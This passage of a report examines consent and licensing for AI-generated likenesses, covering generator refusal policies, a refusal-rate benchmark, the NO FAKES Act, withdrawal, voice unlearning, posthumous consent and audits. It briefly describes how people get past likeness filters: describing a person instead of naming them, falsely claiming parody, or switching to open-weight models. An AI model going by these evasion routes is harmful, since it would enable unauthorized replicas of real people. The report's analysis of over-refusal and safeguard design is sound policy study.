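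| A realistic video of the same senator resigning | Refuse | It would mislead anyone who saw it without an explanation |
| Abraham Lincoln describing his childhood, for a school | Permit | He died in 1865, and viewers know it is a reconstruction |
| The user's father as an astronaut, for a birthday card | Permit | It is private and harmless |
| A sexual image of any real person | Refuse | The harm is severe, and satire or news rarely needs it |

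By the same reasoning, a red entry in the Human Consent Standard should stop the face cream advertisement but not necessarily the cartoon.

Users can get around this approach by lying about their purpose, for example by calling a fake endorsement a parody. The generator should therefore judge the request by how the result would look to someone who hasn't seen the prompt. That test works well for the resignation video, but it will sometimes block good satire that depends on looking real for the first ten seconds.

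### Where a refusal can act

A generator can refuse when it reads the prompt, when the user uploads a reference image, or after it makes the picture but before delivering it.

Checking the prompt takes the least computation because it happens before the generator makes anything. Software can look for names on a blocklist and read the stated purpose, which helps to distinguish a cartoon from an endorsement. Like a registry lookup, this check is unreliable when the prompt describes a person without naming them or when several people share a name. A blocklist will also contain mostly famous people, so it won't protect a private person such as a teacher.

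A private person's face usually enters the system through an uploaded photograph. Software can detect a person in the photograph, but not whether the user is that person, a friend or a stalker. A live video check can confirm that users are uploading their own faces. For anyone else's face, the deployer could ask the person shown to confirm their consent, although that is impractical for something like a birthday card.

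A check on the finished image can catch a famous face even if nobody named the person or the likeness is accidental. It has to compare the face with a database of known people, and a database that covered private people, such as a teacher, would have to include almost everybody, which would be a serious privacy problem. The check also can't show how the user will use the image, since the same portrait of a senator could appear in a news article or an advertisement.

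### Developers' policies and the dispute over Muse

Developers publish only partial accounts of these checks. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's guidelines for its image models describe safeguards for celebrities on both the prompt and the finished image. OpenAI's published safety description of its image model DALL·E 3 lists five measures but specifically mentions intellectual property in only one, changing the user's prompt before generation.

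An AI system can change the prompt to replace a named person with someone generic. That protects the named person, but the user may not learn why the picture shows someone else, and a company with a license would get the wrong face.

Synthesia's requirement of a live consent recording is much clearer, because it amounts to refusing unless the person has given permission. It works for corporate avatars, where the person is available and willing, but a general image generator can't get a recording from someone who is dead, such as Lincoln.

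The talent agency CAA wants a similarly strict rule for everyone. On July 8, 2026, it called on Meta to tighten protections in Muse, its new AI image generator, after growing criticism. CAA said no third party, including an AI model, should use anyone's name, likeness, voice or creative work "without clear, documented consent", according to Ray's *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (2026). The agency also said it had raised concerns on behalf of its clients.

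Taken literally, CAA's rule would let the mayor block the satire. The rule makes more sense for advertisements and endorsements. Those are also where a talent agency earns commission when companies have to ask permission. The word "documented" is the most useful part of the demand, because a generator can check a document but can't determine whether someone privately agreed.

### What the Sony AI benchmark measured

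In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues, most of whom work at Sony AI, tested how often 14 image models refuse. Eleven of the models were proprietary and three had open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each of 201 subjects, including celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, for a total of 1,809 prompts. Three of the nine named the subject, and six only described its appearance. They used a separate AI model to check whether each picture contained a recognisable person, character or logo.

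| Model | Prompts refused | Prompts with a recognisable result |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models, run locally | 0% | 34–44% |
| Stability AI (three models) | 1% each | 38–42% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
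| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |

The refusal rates are fairly reliable because they come from the services' error codes. The rates of recognisable results are less reliable because they come from a judging model that was right only 67.7% of the time on a separate set of 14,809 images that people had labelled.

DALL·E 3 is the exception. It refused only 11% of prompts, but only 18% produced a recognisable subject. The other 71% or so produced images with no recognisable person or thing. Changing the prompts before generation would explain this, though the benchmark can't confirm it.

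Refusal rates also varied widely by type of subject, so a developer's overall rate is a poor guide to how it handles prompts for real people. The Runway and Amazon models refused only 1% or 2% of prompts for logos, but roughly 30% to 70% in the other categories. DALL·E 3 refused logos most often, at 24%.

### The results for celebrities

The benchmark covered 46 celebrities with 414 prompts. When a prompt named the celebrity, the Runway model and both Amazon models refused nearly every time.

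Refusals fell sharply when the prompts described the celebrity without naming them. Runway's model refused between 0% and 2% of these prompts, depending on the style of description, and Amazon's Nova Canvas between 1% and 4%. This suggests that both rely heavily on names. Titan Image G2 still refused 18% to 39%, so it probably uses something more than a list of names. Google's Nano Banana refused more than a third of the descriptions written as prose but only 4% of those written as keywords. Its figures are less certain because Hoag and colleagues had to infer its refusals from an error code labelled "unknown".

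On average, the 14 models refused 4% to 6% of the prompts that didn't name the celebrity and produced a recognisable result for only 7% or 8%. Imagen 4 had the highest rate, at up to 20%. Celebrities were much harder to produce than superheroes, which appeared in nearly half the pictures when the prompts described them without naming them.

The low figure for celebrities may have little to do with deliberate protection. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that some of their descriptions were generic, and a description of a tall man with short hair fits thousands of people. Developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

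The benchmark also doesn't measure how well generators protect people who aren't famous. Even the less well-known subjects came from lists that a language model wrote, so they were prominent enough for the model to name. The benchmark used only text prompts, so it didn't test uploaded photographs, which are the most likely way for someone to misuse the teacher's face.

### Why a high refusal rate can be a bad sign

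None of the 1,809 prompts came with a license, so the benchmark couldn't test whether a model follows a license's terms. Hoag and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they warn against using the results to judge legal compliance. But a reader could easily mistake Titan Image G2's 50% for evidence that it follows such terms best.

Suppose a generator receives 100 requests for the actor in the skincare license. The company submits 60 of them, all within its license, and strangers without permission submit the other 40. Here is how three invented generators would do:

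| Generator | Refusal rate | Licensed requests refused | Unlicensed requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the actor's name | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| Checks the license | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 40% of requests at random | 40% | 24 | 24 |

The generator that blocks the name has the highest refusal rate and makes 60 mistakes, all of them false blocks. The generator that checks the license makes no mistakes, but it has the same refusal rate as the generator that refuses at random, which makes 48. A test of whether a generator respects licenses must therefore include both licensed and unlicensed requests, as Ren's pilot did, and report the share of unlicensed requests allowed and the share of licensed requests refused.

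The error codes wouldn't help either, because most of the services returned the same code for any refusal over content. The code could mean that a name was on a blocklist, that software flagged the prompt as risky, or that the generator made a picture and then withheld it. A request for violent material would presumably produce the same code.

### Letting a licensed user through

The skincare company would have the same problem with a real generator. If the actor is famous enough to be on a blocklist, the generator will refuse to make the company's first moisturiser video, even though the actor signed the license and the company paid for it. The staff may then try describing the actor instead of using the name, which is what someone without permission would do.

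The company might also switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. The three such models in the benchmark refused nothing, so the company could get its videos without any check on dates, products or medical claims. Blanket refusal can therefore push the most legitimate users towards the tools with the fewest safeguards, which leaves the actor worse off.

A verified license should lift the block in a narrow way:

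1. The company proves that the account belongs to the licensee.
2. The deployer confirms with the actor, the talent agent or a registry that the license is genuine and current.
3. The deployer gives the account an exemption for this actor, limited to the products, media and dates in the license.
4. The generator still checks each request and each finished video against the license.
5. Every other restriction stays in place, including the blocks on other people and on sexual content.

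A careless design would go wrong at the third step. If the exemption switched off the celebrity filter for the whole account, a license for one actor would let the company generate every other celebrity.

The company that offers the video tool may be unable to do any of this if the filter belongs to another company's model. The tool company sees only that the request was refused and can't tell whether the cause was the actor's face or something else in the prompt. Model developers could fix this fairly easily by returning a separate code when a likeness permission is missing and accepting proof of a license in reply. The code would also tell people trying to evade the filter what had triggered it, so developers might limit it to verified business accounts.

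### What the NO FAKES Act would require

Members of Congress introduced a revised NO FAKES Act on May 20, 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It covers only "highly realistic" replicas, so it would not apply to the cartoon senator. Liability begins only when somebody makes a replica available to the public, so the birthday card would not create any.

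A company that offers a generator would be liable for the tool only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that at least one of these descriptions applied:

- Its primary design purpose is to produce replicas of specifically identified people without authorization.
- It has little commercial use apart from that.
- The company, or someone working with it, markets it for that purpose.

A website built to clone ten named singers without their permission would plainly qualify, but a general-purpose video generator would not, and the bill expressly protects its maker from liability for the replicas that users publish. The bill doesn't require the maker to consult a registry or refuse requests that name a particular person, so Congress would in effect let developers decide what their systems do by default when no license is on record.

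The clone of Paul Lehrman's voice is a harder case. Lovo allegedly sold it as "Kyle Snow", and a court would have to decide whether a voice sold under an invented name is a replica of a "specifically identified" person. Such a voice should count, because otherwise a company could avoid liability by renaming everyone it copied.

For platforms that host users' uploads, the bill adopts a version of the approach that permits replicas until someone objects. These platforms have no general duty to look for replicas, but once they receive a valid notice, they must remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly host uploads must also remove later copies that match the removed material's digital fingerprint. A newly generated video of the same person would have a different fingerprint, so the teacher would have to send another notice for each new version.

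| Who violates the bill | Minimum payment for an unauthorized replica |
|---|---|
| An individual who publishes it | $5,000 per work |
| A company that publishes it and isn't an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that didn't | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |

If the victim's losses plus the violator's profits come to more, the violator owes that amount instead. Labelling the video as AI-made is no defence. But people and companies other than online services are not liable if they take the replica down as soon as they can after learning of the violation.

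The bill would also give deployers a clearer standard for verifying a license. A license from a living adult would have to be in writing, last no more than ten years and include a reasonably specific description of the uses. The committee's version would require the adult to sign it personally, while the version introduced in May also accepted a representative's signature. Union agreements that address replicas would be exempt from these requirements.

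### The exceptions and the critics

The bill exempts news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit material.

The committee added protection for accidental lookalikes. If an advertiser generates an image of an anonymous woman who resembles a librarian in Ohio, the advertiser isn't liable as long as the resemblance is purely coincidental and either the librarian isn't publicly known or her likeness has no commercial value. This is sensible, since nobody could check a generated face against the whole population. The protection wouldn't apply if the woman resembled a famous actress.

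The critics mostly doubt that the exceptions will work in practice. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a financial incentive to "aggressively over-remove lawful content". The bill's text supports this. A platform that ignores a valid notice risks at least $25,000 if it is wrong, while the bill sets no penalty for removing a lawful video. A platform owes only actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material wasn't a replica at all, but this doesn't help a platform that recognises a replica and believes it is satire.

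According to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, the bill lets people send a counter-notice when a platform removes their videos, which earlier versions didn't allow. They must sign it in front of a notary and explain, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake. The platform may then restore the video, but only if the person depicted doesn't sue, and only after at least 14 days, when a sketch about last night's debate would be out of date. The bill penalises knowingly false removal notices at $25,000 or more each, and a false notice counts as knowing if the sender didn't consider the exceptions in good faith. That should deter some politicians from sending false notices, but a satirist would still have to go to court to collect.

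NetChoice's complaint that the bill fails to set a uniform national standard is also true, because the bill preserves state laws on digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025, including Tennessee's. This helps performers, who would keep whatever protection they already have.

The bill still has broad support. TikTok and YouTube back it, and SAG-AFTRA published an open letter in its favour with more than 16,000 signatures.

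The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, although several senators from both parties wanted more protection for free speech. On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He asked whether the law might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Coons replied that the bill had already been through hearings and committee revisions, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

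Cruz offered to keep working on the text with Blackburn. If the bill doesn't pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

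## Expiry, withdrawal and deletion

The skincare license runs until 28 February 2027, but the actor's permission could end sooner. Software can usually act on a withdrawal that appears in the record. In Ren's pilot, no system allowed a use when the prompt showed that the person had withdrawn permission. Deciding what a withdrawal should stop is harder, and removing a face or voice from systems already trained on it is harder still.

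A consent can end, at least for a time, in four ways:

- The term expires. For the skincare license, this happens at the end of February without anybody doing anything.
- The person withdraws. The actor might revoke the license in October 2026 after hearing that the cream causes rashes.
- The licensee breaches the terms. The company might put the actor in a political advertisement, and the actor might end the license in response.
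- A suspension begins. The permission stops for a while, for example during a strike, and later resumes.

A consent record should have a separate status for each way consent can stop. If it had only "active" and "ended", a program might erase an actor's replica on the first day of a strike, or keep it for years after a withdrawal.

### What each event should stop

When the permission ends, the company may be generating new performances, holding finished videos it hasn't released and showing others that it has. It may also be training a model on the footage, if the license allowed that, and it will be storing the replica. These are reasonable defaults for an advertising license:

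| Activity | Expiry | Withdrawal | Serious breach | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating new performances | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Publishing finished work | Stop | Allow for a short notice period | Stop | Allow, unless the terms forbid it |
| Displaying published work | Stop | Allow until the original end date | Stop if the actor asks | Allow |
| Training on the footage | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
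| Storing the replica | Delete | Delete | Delete, but keep evidence | Keep, but lock |

Expiry is the simplest case because both sides chose the date, but the websites and stations showing the advertisement may not know it. Under SAG-AFTRA's terms for donated public service announcements, the Ad Council and the Partnership to End Addiction must send the union copies of the notices warning stations that the permitted period is about to end. The skincare company's AI agent could send similar notices a month ahead. The company can't recall copies that viewers have saved, so its duty should cover only the placements it controls.

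Only a serious breach should justify ending a license, and the license should list which breaches qualify. If an advertisement runs a day past the agreed end date, the company owes the actor some money, but using the actor's likeness in an unauthorized political advertisement is serious enough to justify ending the license. An accusation alone should only suspend the permission and leave the files in place, because deletion can't be undone and the files might show whether the accusation is true.

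Film studios have more freedom to keep a replica. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, explains that the employer legally owns a replica made for a film but needs the performer's consent to use it in another project. When consent ends, the studio may therefore still have a working replica that it mustn't use. According to a summary by the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 film and television agreement reduces the risk of leaks by requiring studios to give access only to people with a legitimate business need. The summary lists no duty to delete the replica.

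### The bar on using replicas during a strike

The 2026 agreement also suspends studios' use of a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes the rule as forbidding studios from replacing performers with their replicas.

This reverses the earlier position. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA told members that if they had consented before a strike, the studio could use their replica during it, to the extent they had agreed. The union added that this wouldn't weaken a strike, but a studio that already had the consents it needed to finish a film could have carried on without its cast.

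The two conditions leave some uses outside the bar. A studio can presumably continue the minor edits that never needed consent. It could also use replicas to dub films that began shooting before July 2027, because the new consent rule for dubbing doesn't cover them. Dead performers are a harder case because the estate can refuse permission but the performer can't refuse to work. The condition therefore doesn't fit, and the union and the studios may disagree about whether the bar applies.

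TRT World reported that the video game agreement lets performers suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike. The performer has to act, whereas the film rule restricts the studio directly. The games rule is clearer about finished work because it refers only to new material.

A strike can affect thousands of licenses on the same day, and asking every performer to update a record would be impractical. The union could instead publish one notice that generators check, as long as each consent record identifies the union agreement it falls under. Generators would also have to stop jobs already in their queues. Otherwise, an AI agent that ordered 300 scenes the night before the strike could keep receiving them for a week.

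The parties should also agree whether a suspension extends the license. If the license does not cover this, the original end date should apply, because the actor may already have licensed their likeness to another company for the following months.

### Why contracts often protect finished work

Many contracts let a licensee keep using what it made before the permission ended. ElevenLabs does this in its Voice Library, where people share clones of their own voices with other customers, sometimes for payment. Under its *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), a person can choose to remove a voice at any time, but customers keep access to clips they generate before the end of a notice period.

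Without such a rule, an audiobook publisher that has paid for a narrated novel could lose the whole recording, and one performer in a film could threaten to withdraw a scene that hundreds of other people worked on. Finished work also avoids the problem of unforeseeable outputs that Pistilli and Trevelin describe, because everyone can already see what the person's likeness says and does.

These reasons are weaker for advertisements, which are cheaper to replace and which viewers take as current recommendations. If the actor withdrew because the moisturiser causes rashes, an advertisement still running in January would recommend a product the actor now thinks is harmful. The license should let the actor have published advertisements taken down early for a serious reason like this, even if they stay up after other withdrawals.

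Protecting finished work also gives the licensee an incentive to stockpile. A customer who learns that a voice is leaving the library could generate thousands of clips before the notice period ends and use them for years. A license could prevent this by protecting only work that existed on the day of withdrawal, or by capping how much the licensee may generate afterwards.

### Whether a person can give up the right to withdraw

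Some contracts go further and make the permission itself irrevocable. The argument for this is that adults make binding commitments all the time, and that actors benefit from being able to do so. A company won't build a year's campaign around a face it could lose the right to use next week, or will pay much less for it. ElevenLabs, for example, may pay a higher rate to people who choose a longer notice period in its Voice Library. They can lengthen the period later but can't shorten it.

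The argument against irrevocable licenses is that a likeness stays attached to the person after the deal. Unlike a car that someone has sold, a replica made from an actor at 25 will still appear to speak for the same person at 45. An irrevocable license for new performances also commits the actor to unwritten scripts. Dougherty's condition that the person hasn't revoked consent doesn't settle the dispute over whether someone can give up the power to revoke it.

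Whether a person should be able to withdraw a likeness license depends largely on whether the license is more like a sale of property or a permission. A sale should stand even if the seller later has a change of heart, while a permission should last only as long as the person continues to give it. American law has elements of both. People can license their publicity rights as property, but the NO FAKES Act would limit a living adult's replica license to ten years.

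A good compromise is to let actors withdraw at any time but require them to compensate the licensee. An actor who walks out of a play may have to compensate the theatre, but courts don't normally order the actor back on stage. The actor in the skincare license could likewise stop new performances and pay for work the company had begun and could no longer use. The comparison is imperfect because a replica doesn't force the actor to work, but audiences will still attribute the new words to the actor. The compensation would need a cap, perhaps the fee the actor received. A large bill would have made a right to withdraw useless to Adam Coy, who earned only $1,000 from his license.

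Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time, although the withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. This right applies only where the company relies on consent. The company may instead rely on a contract with the person, or on its "legitimate interests", meaning business reasons that the person's own interests don't outweigh.

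ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) gives both of these as grounds for providing its services, including voice cloning. The company also relies on consent when it uses voice data to check that a voice belongs to the user. To develop its AI models, it relies on legitimate interests, or on consent where the law requires it. For a European, withdrawing consent may therefore affect little beyond the identity check, and they would have to use other rights, such as objecting to the processing or requesting deletion.

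Kyutai, an AI laboratory, relies on volunteers' consent to train speech models on their recordings. Under the *Privacy Policy* for its voice donation project, it keeps a donor's recordings for 15 years unless the donor withdraws, in which case it deletes them. However, Kyutai also makes the resulting models available to the public, and deleting a donor's recordings won't change copies that people have already downloaded.

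### What deletion can reach

After a company clones a voice, it usually has the original recordings and a model of that voice. There are usually also finished clips, backups and copies that customers have downloaded. If the company used the recordings to improve its general speech model, they also influenced that model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The company can erase the recordings and the individual voice model like any other files, though backups may take longer. Removing the recordings' influence from the general model is harder because each recording slightly changed a very large number of weights, and no particular group of weights contains the voice. The company could train a new model without the recordings, but doing that for every withdrawal would be extremely expensive. Researchers are therefore developing machine unlearning, which modifies a trained model so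 that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on a version of VoiceBox, a Meta speech model that can imitate a person from a short sample. They trained the model to respond to samples from chosen speakers with a random voice, while continuing to imitate everyone else. According to an automatic measure of voice similarity, the altered model was more than 75% worse at imitating the chosen speakers and about 2.8% worse at imitating others. The method needed roughly five minutes of audio from each chosen speaker.

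That result is useful, but it shows what the model will produce, not whether the recordings still influence it. A model that can imitate any voice from a sample could imitate the actor even if it had never been trained on the actor's recordings. Retraining without those recordings would honour a request to delete data but would not stop the imitation. Teaching the model to answer with a random voice reduces the imitation without proving that the recordings no longer influence the model. Even if the similarity score is low, further training might bring the voice back.

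A license should keep the actor's recordings out of shared models from the start and require the company to build the replica as a separate file, so that deleting it is manageable. If the actor permits wider training, the license should explain plainly that withdrawing consent will stop future training but probably won't undo what the model has already learned.

### Binker Cosen's argument and ElevenLabs' terms

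Binker Cosen argues that revocable consent on consumer platforms is more of a promise than a technical guarantee. However carefully a platform obtains the initial consent, later control depends on what it chooses to offer:

1. Users may want to keep their replica but stop the platform from training on their data, and many platforms make them accept both or leave.
2. Deletion typically covers the replica in the user's account, and it may be unclear whether effects on other models remain.
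3. Users can't inspect the platform's systems to see what it kept.
4. If they sue, they may need evidence from inside the company just to get past the first stage of the case.

The training claim in the Lovo lawsuit illustrates the last step, because the actors had to explain a process they had few ways to observe.

ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), updated on 9 October, provide a good test of the argument. They apply outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Britain and Switzerland. Together with the rules for the Voice Library, they give users these options:

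| What a user might want | What the terms allow |
|---|---|
| Delete their voice model | Yes, on request through the account |
| Keep the voice but stop further training | Yes, through a setting |
| Undo training that has already happened | No |
| Withdraw the company's license to their recordings | No, it is "perpetual and irrevocable" |
| Remove a shared voice immediately | No, existing users keep it for the notice period |
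| Apply stricter moderation to existing users of a shared voice | No, only to new ones |

ElevenLabs lets users keep a replica while opting out of training, which is better than the first step Binker Cosen describes. Her point about deletion holds, since opting out has no effect on earlier uses or on anything that resulted from them. ElevenLabs also tells users that they can't withdraw the license to the recordings, so even "promise" overstates what it offers there.

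The license matters less if the company erases the recordings. ElevenLabs promises not to keep data it generates about a voice for more than three years after the user's last interaction, unless the law requires or allows longer. It also promises not to sell anyone's voice on a standalone basis without permission. These promises limit what the company may do, but users have to trust it to keep them.

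The last row in the table could cause serious trouble. Suppose a narrator shares a voice without moderation and then hears it in political propaganda. Turning on moderation affects only customers who add the voice afterwards. The narrator can remove the voice, but the propagandist can keep using it under the old setting until the notice period ends. ElevenLabs can remove any shared voice at any time, so the narrator's best option is to report the customer and hope the company acts.

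European users have somewhat more protection. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024) also called the license irrevocable, but allowed withdrawal under the terms or applicable law, and did not call the license perpetual. This suggests that a company can run the same kind of service with a narrower license when the law requires one.

Anyone who uploads a recording under the October 2026 terms must have the right to grant ElevenLabs a perpetual license to use the voice, including for new products. The skincare company has permission to use the actor's voice only in moisturiser advertisements, and only until February 2027, so it can't accept these terms without claiming rights it doesn't have. It would need to negotiate a narrower agreement before uploading anything.

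The actor might not be able to request deletion directly either, because the replica would be in the company's account. Under its privacy policy, ElevenLabs refers people to the business customer when it handles their data for that customer. The skincare license should therefore require the company to delete the replica within a fixed period and have its suppliers do the same.

### Who decides after a death

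The skincare license has no term on whether the company may continue the campaign until February if the actor dies in November 2026. The rule in the union's yogurt example requires the estate's permission only for uses outside the original description. That rule would be fair for such a short campaign, although the company would be wise to pause the advertisements and speak to the family before resuming them.

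For new uses, the company has to find someone entitled to agree. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* explains that this will usually be the estate, and advises representatives to register in states that keep a list, such as California. If a producer approaches the union instead, the union will first make sure the producer has tried every reasonable way to find the representative. SAG-AFTRA also expected to set up a system for members to leave instructions about their replicas.

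In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that even clear consent from the person before death doesn't settle these questions, because the replica keeps changing afterwards. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, plainly agreed to a replica and recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could build an interactive version of him. But the replica depends on outside language models that may be replaced, and a German newspaper reported that his wife would own it and could decide whether to delete it. She was unsure whether she would ever use it.

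In other cases there was no consent to begin with. In 2024, synthetic videos showed the late Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting fans. His father said nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the videos to be removed.

Shi and DiFranzo also examined the public pages of 93 services, including memorial sites, chatbots of the dead, pet memorials and general cloning tools. They rated information about consent or authority as thin for 82 services, about objecting for 82, and about deletion or export for 77. The label is strict, since the 82 services rated thin on objections include 52 that had a general reporting form. Only 11 described a clearer process for impersonation complaints or removal. One person did most of the coding. The study also didn't test the services themselves, so some may handle disputes better than their websites suggest. A relative without an account would still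 have trouble finding out how to object.

One proposed solution is to let affected people ask for a review without giving each of them a veto. For example, a brother who appears in the training videos could have his own footage removed without erasing the whole replica. This is sensible for shared material, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail when a widow wants to keep a replica and the children want it deleted.

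StoryFile's *Authentic Interactions Launches Digital Likeness Directive* describes Authentic Interactions' open standard, the Digital Likeness Directive. It is a document in which a person records what they permit during life and after death, with separate choices for text, voice and video, for audience, and for commercial use. The person can also name a steward, who can pause, narrow or end a use after the person's death but can never permit more than the person did. The permission lasts 25 years by default, and the platform must then delete the replica.

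If the person left no directive, the executor decides while the estate is open. Otherwise authority passes to the spouse or partner, then a majority of the adult children, then parents, then siblings. An objection from someone of equal or higher rank suspends the decision until the family or a court resolves the dispute. Once a verified person challenges a replica, the platform has 14 days to show valid permission or remove it.

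Under these rules, Qiao's father could have had the videos removed if nobody ranked above him and the platform had adopted the standard. But a viral video can spread widely in fourteen days, so platforms should hide disputed public videos while they check. In the family dispute, the widow would win because she outranks the children. This is predictable but may be unfair if she married the deceased a year before the death and the children had supplied most of the recordings. Shi and DiFranzo's review would give the children a way to reclaim that material.

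The rule that a steward can only narrow the permission is the best part of the proposal. It protects the dead person from an heir who needs money, and software can apply it easily by rejecting any change that adds a use. But it would also prevent a steward from approving a charity film that the person would have loved but never thought to mention. People who want to leave room for such requests could name the kinds of use a steward may approve. The sample record also has no field for changes to the underlying model, which was one of the main uncertainties in Bommer's case.

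StoryFile and its partner company Lookalike sell digital recreations of people, and they acknowledge that this gives critics reason to be suspicious. Adopting the standard is voluntary, and StoryFile concedes that the standard can't stop someone using open-source tools.

A person may also lose the ability to decide while still alive, for example because of dementia. The directive treats living people as their own stewards, which doesn't help someone who can no longer understand a request. ElevenLabs tells residents of India that they can nominate somebody to exercise their data rights after death or incapacity. A likeness license should let every licensor do the same. The nominee should be able to stop new performances but not approve any.

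## Verifying that the limits were kept

Suppose the skincare license ends in February 2027 and the company tells the actor that it made 400 videos, all within the terms. The actor has seen perhaps a dozen of them online. The company may well be telling the truth, but the actor has no way to verify it.

An auditor working for the actor might try to establish any of three claims:

- **The system applies the license.** When someone requests a video that the license doesn't cover, the software refuses or asks.
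- **The log is complete.** Every video of the actor that the system made has an entry.
- **Nobody made anything elsewhere.** No employee took a copy of the replica home, and nobody fed the actor's photograph to a different generator.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A thousand test requests could show that the generator refuses sunscreen advertisements, but they would not detect an employee who has a copy of the voice model on a laptop. A complete log could still include 30 prohibited sunscreen advertisements, so completeness does not prove that the limits were kept. No audit can prove that nobody made anything with the likeness elsewhere, because the auditor would have to search everywhere. An auditor can only look for counterexamples and check that the company made copying difficult.

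| Evidence | Does the system apply the license? | Is the log complete? | Did anyone make anything elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test requests | Yes, for the kinds of request tested | No help | No help |
| Random sample of logged videos | Yes, for videos in the log | No help | No help |
| The company's usage report | Only if it describes each use | Only the company's word | No help |
| Signed log | Lets an auditor recheck decisions | Exposes later deletions, but not missing entries | No help |
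| Invoices and advertising accounts | No help | Exposes gaps if the totals differ | Sometimes |
| Watermark or provenance record on a video found online | No help | Exposes a gap if the video has no entry | Sometimes, if it identifies another tool |
| Likeness matching | No help | Finds videos to look up in the log | Yes, on the platforms it scans |
| Limits on access to the replica | No help | No help | Reduce the risk |

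### Usage reports

Under the Interactive Media Agreement, video game studios that employ SAG-AFTRA performers must send a report on their use of replicas within 90 days of a game's release. The report must identify the characters for which the studio used a replica and explain how it calculated the performer's pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The union plans to use the reports to find and correct violations, Slator reported.

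In its May 2025 comparison of the two sides' proposals, the union SAG-AFTRA argued that performers need to know what a studio had their characters do, and that this is more useful than a description of the characters. It also wanted studios to report the amount of material as well as the payment, since a performer who sees only the payment can't tell how much work it covers. Some games have hundreds of hours of play, so performers can't realistically check for themselves. The final terms, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describe them, include the pay calculation but no account of what the characters do.

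Even so, the union can use the pay calculation to check a studio's report. Slator puts the rate at one session fee for every 300 generated lines, with about ten words to a line. If a studio reports 600 lines, the performer should receive two session fees, and the cloned dialogue should total about 6,000 words. Fans often extract all the dialogue from a game's files. If they found 9,000 words in the cloned voice, the union would have good reason to question the studio's count.

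That check doesn't work for dialogue that the software composes during play, because there is no fixed script to count. A report from the game's first three months also can't cover conversations in its second year. The studio should therefore report regularly for as long as the character produces new dialogue.

The union's agreement for smaller, independent games sets a better standard. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024), an employer must fully describe how it used the characters and the material it made with the replica, and must work with the union to determine usage. Outsiders had no technology to track replica use automatically, according to the same bulletin, so the union depended on what employers told it. The skincare company could meet this standard with a spreadsheet listing the script, product, countries and dates for each of its 400 videos.

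When performers license a replica through an intermediary, their contract should include a separate duty for the intermediary to report each customer and use. Davis+Gilbert point out that a game producer does not need to obtain consent itself if an authorized third party, such as an AI licensing platform, supplies a replica made outside the games agreement. The platform may then know about the game long before the performer does.

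### Replica security, transfer and arbitration

A usage report covers what the company did with the replica, but someone could use a stolen copy to make videos that the report never lists. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 film and television agreement requires studios to restrict who can open replicas and to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect them from unauthorized access, use or copying.

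An auditor can measure little against a standard like "commercially reasonable." A license could instead require the company to encrypt the replica, disable exports and keep a log of everyone who opens it. The auditor could then ask about unexpected access, such as someone in accounting opening an actor's voice model. The log can't prove that nobody copied the file or that the company deleted it when the license ended, but it narrows the list of people to question.

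The agreement also keeps a studio responsible for the performer's protections after it transfers a replica to another company. The studio is released only if the union approves the buyer's financial responsibility and the buyer commits in writing to honour the protections, including the right to arbitrate. The union has 21 days to respond and can't withhold approval unreasonably. Without this rule, a studio could sell the replica to a company with no assets, and the performer would have no one to recover money from.

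Audit findings are only useful if somebody can rule on them. SAG-AFTRA reported that by May 2025 it and the game companies had tentatively agreed to send replica disputes to arbitrators from a list they would choose together for relevant expertise. Expertise matters because the evidence may consist of generation logs and a disputed watermark. The union and the employer would split the arbitrator's costs, which would spare the performer a large bill. As in film, the arbitrator could award only money.

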